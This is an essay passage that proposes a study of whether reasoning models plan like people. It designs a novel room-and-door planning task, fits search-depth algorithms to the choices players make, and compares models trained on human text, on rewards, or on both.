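Most reasoning models have learned from both human text and rewards, so imitation and shared pressure could each have shaped them. During reward training, for example, R1-Zero's traces came to include reconsideration and alternative approaches. People's writing contains examples of both, and rewards can strengthen such behaviors. But the theorem suggests that rewards might also develop efficient backtracking from very little, so the finished traces fit either explanation.

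Examining a model before reward training can rule out that training as the source of any behavior the model already shows. The behavior still may not have come from people, because developers often train models on other models' reasoning traces, and the web now contains a great deal of model-written text. A new model could copy backtracking from an older one that had developed it through rewards.

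A model may also get its words and its search procedure from different sources. It could learn from people to write "wait, let me check that", while rewards determine when it writes this and what it does next. The trace would then sound human even if the search was not human-like. A model could also search in a human-like way without sounding human, as when Qwen stopped writing out its judgments but kept trying alternatives.

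The source of the myopic choices that Chen and colleagues found in four-in-a-row is just as hard to identify. The models may have learned the habit from people, who also choose myopically when they are new to a game. People and models may instead have arrived separately at shallow search as a sensible response to unreliable predictions. Or the models may have a difficulty that people don't face in the same form, such as combining values scattered through a long trace. All three explanations predict the same shallow choices, so telling them apart would require comparing models that differ only in whether they learned from human deliberation, from rewards or from both.

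## What would a convincing test look like?

A convincing study would first test whether a model searches for plans as people do. Once researchers can recognise human-like search, they could compare models that differ only in their training to find out where it comes from. The study described here is a proposal. Other researchers have tried many of its parts separately, and their results shaped the design.

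### An unfamiliar task with a known tree

According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, a good planning task is hard enough that good decisions require thinking several steps ahead, but simple enough to model. It should also be new to the players, engaging and easy to explain. They suggest four-in-a-row, but it is less suitable for testing future models because the published papers, code and game logs may end up in training data.

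In the proposed task, a player moves through a series of rooms and tries to finish with the most points. The first room has three doors and every later room has two, so four moves give $3\times2\times2\times2=24$ routes. Each passage between rooms adds or subtracts a stated number of points. Each room also has a forecast, which estimates the best total still available from there and can be wrong by up to 50 points. A program generates new rooms for every problem, so the researchers know the whole tree of routes and no player can have memorised it.

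The forecasts give every player the same heuristic values, which makes it harder to mistake a difference in values for a difference in depth. Some players may distrust the forecasts, so the fitted algorithms would still need a weight for how much each player relies on the forecasts.

After choosing a door, players would also state the total they expect to finish with. A player who has thought a route through to its end should know roughly what that total will be. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, reports that this kind of question can reveal differences that accuracy scores miss. Her group asked people and reasoning models to solve grid puzzles and explain the rule. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models.

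### The same information and practice

That puzzle study also shows how easily people and models can end up doing different tasks. People saw coloured grids, while the models read digits that stood for the colours. On one puzzle, Gemini used numerical properties of the digits, which people could not see.

Differences in preparation can be just as misleading. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at judging verbs in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

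In the proposed study, everyone would read the same instructions and the same written list of passages, solve 20 practice problems with feedback, and take a short quiz on the rules. The quiz is needed because a planner who misunderstands the task can look like someone acting from habit, as Kuperwajs and colleagues report for the two-step task. A separate group would get a drawn map, to measure how much the written format changes people's choices. This design would answer Orr and colleagues' complaint that nobody had given people the text version of Centaur's experiments.

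Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz write in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that language models can fail at sums with large numbers because of how their tokens divide the digits, and that dividing the digits from right to left greatly improves the results. The task would therefore use small numbers, and a separate arithmetic test would show whether a model can add them.

One hundred people would take part in a first session of 60 problems. Forty of them would return for four more sessions, bringing their total to 300 problems each, so that researchers could compare novices with experienced players. Models would also take the test at two levels of experience, after the 20 practice problems and after 300 problems with feedback. Researchers could put those 300 problems in the prompt or use them for further training. Neither is quite like human practice, so they should try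 both.

### Deciding in advance what counts as human-like

Before collecting the main data, the researchers would register which signatures of human search they will test and how large each must be. Testing only the direction of an effect is too weak a standard. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 open models with people on text versions of 13 psychology tasks. In the Stroop task, where a word such as "red" appears in another colour, the conflict interfered with the models' answers much more than with people's. A test that checked only for interference would have counted this as a match. Larger models were not consistently closer to people.

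A pilot study would supply the human range for each signature. A model would match a signature if its value fell within the middle 90% of values for people with similar experience. The researchers would report each signature separately, since a model may match only some of them.

A convincing test would also score task performance separately from similarity to people. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its method differs from ours. A model that examines all 24 routes in the task and always picks the best one would be an excellent planner, even though it would fail a test of similarity to people.

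### Algorithms that recommend different doors

The researchers would fit several algorithms to each player's choices. The simplest family searches a fixed number of moves ahead, adds up the points on the way, and then relies on the forecast:

$$V_d(a)=\max_{\text{routes of }d\text{ moves starting with }a}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{d} r_t+f(s_d)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the number of points for move $t$, and $f(s_d)$ is the forecast in the room reached after $d$ moves. With $d=1$, the choice is myopic. With $d=4$, the player has searched every route to its end, where the forecast is zero. The same equation would measure depth in people and models, which avoids comparing a fitted depth for one with the length of a written line of moves for the other.

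A third algorithm searches to the end but stops at any large loss and counts everything beyond it as zero, as people tended to do in the six-box task. The last is a shortcut that finds the largest gain in the list, traces the route back to the start and takes the door where that route begins, without comparing totals.

In the following problem, the largest single gain is 150 points and lies beyond door B:

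| Door | Points for the first move | Forecast in the next room | Best total actually available from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +10 | −40 |
| B | −100 | +110 | +140 |
| C | −10 | +15 | +25 |

If the only large loss is the one at door B, the algorithms value the doors as follows:

| Algorithm | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | 30 | 10 | 5 | A |
| Full search | −20 | 40 | 15 | B |
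| Search that stops at large losses | −20 | −100 | 15 | C |
| Largest-gain shortcut | no total | no total | no total | B |

One choice on this problem can separate three of the algorithms, but it can't separate full search from the shortcut. A problem that puts the largest gain on a route with a poor total would separate those two. Before testing anyone, the researchers would generate thousands of problems and keep those on which the algorithms disagree most.

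They would then run model recovery with the planned number of problems, and redesign the set if any algorithm was the best fit to its own simulated choices less than 90% of the time. Some simulated players should follow the rules imperfectly, either by misreading a number or by examining their favourite door more closely than the rest. The second kind matters because a similar imbalance in written trees could explain part of the myopia that Chen and colleagues found.

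The researchers would fit each algorithm to a player's choices on ordinary problems, then use it to predict the player's choices on held-out problems, so that a flexible algorithm could not score best by fitting noise. The held-out problems would include all the altered ones described below. An algorithm that had captured the player's method should predict the player's choices on the altered problems without being refitted.

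### A ceiling for the predictions

Even the right algorithm will not predict every choice, because people differ and are inconsistent. The researchers therefore need to know how well one person's choices predict another's. For each problem, they could predict a person's door from the shares of other people who chose each door, and measure the average negative log-likelihood. A language model's choices on the same problem would supply a second prediction. Its score relative to the human ceiling would be

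$$\frac{\text{NLL}_{\text{guess}}-\text{NLL}_{\text{model}}}{\text{NLL}_{\text{guess}}-\text{NLL}_{\text{other people}}}.$$

Guessing among three doors gives a log loss of 1.10. If other people's choices give 0.70 and the language model's give 0.80, the score is $0.30/0.40=0.75$. A score near 1 would mean the model predicts a person about as well as other people do.

A fitted algorithm could beat this limit if it has learned a particular person's habits. The researchers would repeat some problems later with new room names to find out how consistent each person is. They could also train a neural network on the human choices, as Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest, and look at the problems where it predicts those choices better than any of the algorithms. Those problems might reveal a strategy missing from the fitted algorithms.

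### How many choices are enough?

Suppose one algorithm gives a particular door a probability of 0.7 and its rival gives it 0.3. If the first algorithm is right, the player takes that door 70% of the time. Each such choice multiplies the odds in its favour by $0.7/0.3$, and each other choice multiplies them by $0.3/0.7$. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises by

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx0.34$$

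per choice. This is the information in one choice, measured in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Odds of 100 to 1 require $\ln 100\approx4.61$ nats, or about 14 choices on average.

Fourteen choices are too few for a study to rely on, because reaching 100 to 1 requires the player to take the predicted door in at least 10 of them, which happens only 58% of the time. To have a 95% chance of reaching 100 to 1, the researchers need 36 choices. They can reduce this number considerably by choosing problems where the two probabilities are further apart. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, three choices would be enough on average, while probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 would require more than 200.

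The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent. A model that gives the same answer ten times to the same prompt has provided one piece of evidence, not ten. People's choices are related too, because each person has favourite doors and lasting habits. If a player makes $m$ choices with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, they carry roughly as much information about players in general as

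$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent choices. With 20 choices and a correlation of 0.1, that is about seven.

The study needs even more choices if the player mixes algorithms. Suppose a player follows the first algorithm on three quarters of turns and its rival on the rest. The player then takes the first algorithm's door 60% of the time, and reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the first algorithm takes about 27 choices on average instead of 14. Concluding that the player uses only the first algorithm would also be wrong, because the player uses both. Telling this mixture apart from the pure first algorithm would take about 200 choices, so the study should include mixtures among the candidates and use problems where the candidates' predictions differ more. If the player used each algorithm half the time, no number of choices would favour either one.

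### Changing the problem

A fitted algorithm could predict a language model's behavior well on ordinary problems even if the model uses a different algorithm that nobody thought to fit. Five deliberate changes would reduce the risk of this mistake, because each should affect some algorithms and not others.

**Raising the penalty for looking.** In this version, the list hides the points, and players ask to see one passage at a time. The penalty for each look starts at zero and then rises. It would be deducted from people's bonuses and models' scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that models lack the cost pressure that keeps people's deliberation tied to their decisions. To test this, the researchers would tell some models about the penalty without training them on it, and train others with it.

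Researchers could impose time pressure by giving people fewer seconds and models fewer tokens before stopping the trace and asking for an answer. Seconds can't be converted into tokens, so the researchers could choose limits that reduce both groups' scores by the same proportion on ordinary problems, then compare which problems each group gets wrong.

A convincing test would add a large early loss without changing any route's total. The first move through one door would lose 100 more points, and both passages out of the next room would win 100 more. The forecast in that room would also rise by 100, so the door's myopic value would stay the same. A player who then starts avoiding the door is reacting to the loss itself, which could reflect pruning or a general dislike of losses. To distinguish the two, a control version would put the loss on the last move and the compensation on the move before.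 A player who dislikes losses should avoid those routes too, but pruning would have no effect because nothing lies beyond the loss.

The researchers would change the points on the second, third or fourth move so that a different door becomes best, while keeping the first moves and all the forecasts the same. A player who switches doors after changes to the third move but not the fourth is looking three moves ahead. In some problems, the researchers would instead change where a passage leads, to avoid mistaking stored predictions for search.

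**Removing written steps.** People would solve some problems with a notepad and others without, while models would solve some with a reasoning trace and others by answering immediately. The match is imperfect, because a person without notes can still think for a minute. With open models, the researchers could also change one number in the trace, such as a total from −40 to +40. If the trace guides the choice, the model should become more likely to choose the door with that total.

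| Change | Human-like selective search | Full search | Myopic choice | Largest-gain shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking costs more | Fewer looks, with the least useful ones dropped first | Looks at everything at any price | Looks only at the first moves | Stops after finding a large gain |
| Less time or fewer tokens | Choices fit a shallower search | Whole routes go unexamined, depending on the order of search | Little change | Misses large gains late in the list |
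| Large early loss, same totals | Avoids the door | No change | No change | May prefer the door, if the compensation creates the largest gain |
| Distant outcome changes | Switches if the change is within its depth | Always switches | Never switches | Switches only if a different gain becomes the largest |
| No notes or trace | Shallower choices | Many more mistakes | Little change | Little change |

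The first column describes how people may behave, so people have to take the same tests. If experienced players don't avoid the early loss in this task, a model that avoids it would be less like them. The evidence for human-like search would be strong if the same algorithm, with similar parameters, best predicted both people and a model, and if both responded to the changes in similar ways.

### Crossing human text with rewards

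To separate inheritance from convergence, the researchers would train new models in four ways:

| | No reward for good routes | Reward for good routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine-generated text** | Baseline | Reward only |
| **Human text** | Text only | Text and reward |

The machine-generated text would come from a program that describes rooms, passages and sums without recommending a route. All four groups would train on it, since they need its vocabulary to take the test. The two human-text groups would also train on ordinary writing from before chatbots were common, so that they don't learn deliberation from other models. The other two groups would train on an equal amount of additional machine-generated text. The reward would depend only on the total at the end of a route, not on how the model reached its decision.

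Another pair of groups would be trained on human text without the passages in which people weigh options. If human-like search disappeared in these groups, those passages would be its likely source. This would extend Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of texts rich and poor in backtracking.

Some text-only models may not answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a model's abilities can still show in the probabilities it gives to different completions. The researchers would therefore compare the probabilities of the three door names instead of requiring a well-formed answer.

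Suppose each model receives a score from 0 to 1 for its likeness to people across the registered signatures. If the average is 0.1 for the baseline, 0.2 for reward only, 0.5 for text only and 0.6 for both, the effect of human text is

$$\frac{(0.5-0.1)+(0.6-0.2)}{2}=0.4,$$

and the effect of reward is 0.1. This would favour inheritance. Other patterns would support different conclusions:

| Baseline | Reward only | Text only | Text and reward | What it would support |
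|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | High | Inheritance from human text |
| Low | High | Low | High | Convergence through similar problems and rewards |
| Low | Low | Low | High | Human text supplies parts of the search, and reward develops them |
| Low | High | High | High | Either source is enough, so the origin in existing models stays open |
| Low | Low | High | Low | Models inherit human-like search, and reward replaces it |
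| Low | Low | Low | Low | Neither source produces it in these models |
| High | High | High | High | The test is too easy, or the shared setup produces the likeness |

Evidence already exists about one half of this comparison. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people to compare base models with versions that had received further training. The further training made models worse at predicting people's responses, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Across four generations of Qwen models, the gap for instruction-trained versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16, even though the base models kept improving.

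These results best fit the row in which reward replaces what the model learned from text. But all the models had learned from human text, and their further training involved more than rewards for correct answers. A model can also get worse at predicting people without changing how it searches. And further training doesn't have to make a model less like people. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, which was further trained on human choices, became better at predicting people on new tasks.

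### Repetition, cost and imperfect controls

Ten thousand choices from one network are evidence about only that network, and the star-graph results varied irregularly enough to suggest that luck affects what a model learns. The researchers would therefore train each group from five random starting points in each of two architectures, an ordinary transformer and one that feeds its activations back before answering. The two additional groups bring the total to six, which makes $6\times5\times2=60$ models.

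A well-funded laboratory can afford to train sixty small models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1 billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens therefore needs about $1.2\times10^{20}$ operations, or three and a half days on a chip that performs $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second. All sixty would take about 210 chip-days, not counting reward training or the extra passes in the second architecture. Models three times as large, trained on three times as much text, would need nine times as much computation.

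The human part is less demanding. If sessions last an hour, the 100 people would spend 260 hours on the task. The most demanding part may be preparing the text, because it is impossible to remove every trace of deliberation from human writing, and a strict filter would also remove other things.

The controls have other weaknesses. People wrote the program that generates the machine text, designed the architecture and chose the rewards, so even the reward-only models are influenced by humans. Those models might also fail to learn the task. We could then learn nothing about convergence from a low likeness score, because a model that can't plan has no search to compare.

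The researchers should therefore save copies of each model throughout training and compare copies that earn similar scores. *CogBattery* includes a similar check, comparing people only with models that reach a minimum level on each task, and several of the gaps it found between people and models remained. But matching scores has a drawback, because reward training may change both how well a model plans and how it does so. The study should therefore also report the unmatched comparison.

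Convergence also depends on which pressures people and models share, such as pressure to limit thinking. If the budget allows more models, the next group to add would receive rewards minus a penalty for every token. If only these models became more human-like, that would point to the penalty as the cause.

### What could still mislead the researchers

An accidental cue could invalidate all of this. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, then usually reached for the helper. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the scenes where the climber was pushed down, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed it. The original team's lead author disputed that study, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no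 significant preference for the helper.

In the room task, the best door might come first in the list or have the longest name too often. Before the study begins, the researchers should ask people who doubt their hypothesis to look for such cues in the problems. They should also check whether a simple program can choose well from the names and order alone.

Wording can have a similar effect, so each problem should appear in several paraphrases, and conclusions should hold across them. Asking a model to imagine that it is a particular participant is unlikely to help. When Binz and colleagues gave models details such as age, nationality and education, the models' predictions of individual people hardly changed.

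Publishing the task will also make it familiar to new models. The researchers could release the program that generates problems but keep some room layouts and stories private. If a new model does much better on the published versions than on the private ones, familiarity is a likely explanation.

Hidden reasoning is less of a problem for this study than for one that extracts trees from text. If a model shows only a summary of its reasoning, researchers can still run every test except editing the trace, though they might be unable to switch the reasoning off or limit it precisely. Only open models would allow all the tests. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) also recommends them, because researchers can examine how they were trained.

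A visible trace may also be hard to read, as R1-Zero's traces were. If a reader or a labelling program misses steps written in shorthand, a deep search will look shallow. Researchers should ask people to label a sample of traces from every model, and should count unreadable passages as missing data rather than as an absence of search. They can also check the depth using choices alone, by changing a distant outcome and seeing whether the model's choice changes.

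Finally, the commercial models in the study will probably be out of date by the time it appears. The growing gap across Qwen generations shows that results from one generation may not hold for the next. Recording exact model versions would make clear which systems the results describe, and an automated test would let others test new models without recruiting people again. The sixty specially trained models would stay relevant longer, because their purpose is to test the effects of training. But they would be far smaller than commercial models, and an effect of human text at 1 billion parameters might weaken or disappear at a larger scale. Repeating the comparison at two or three sizes would show whether the effect grows or shrinks as models get larger.
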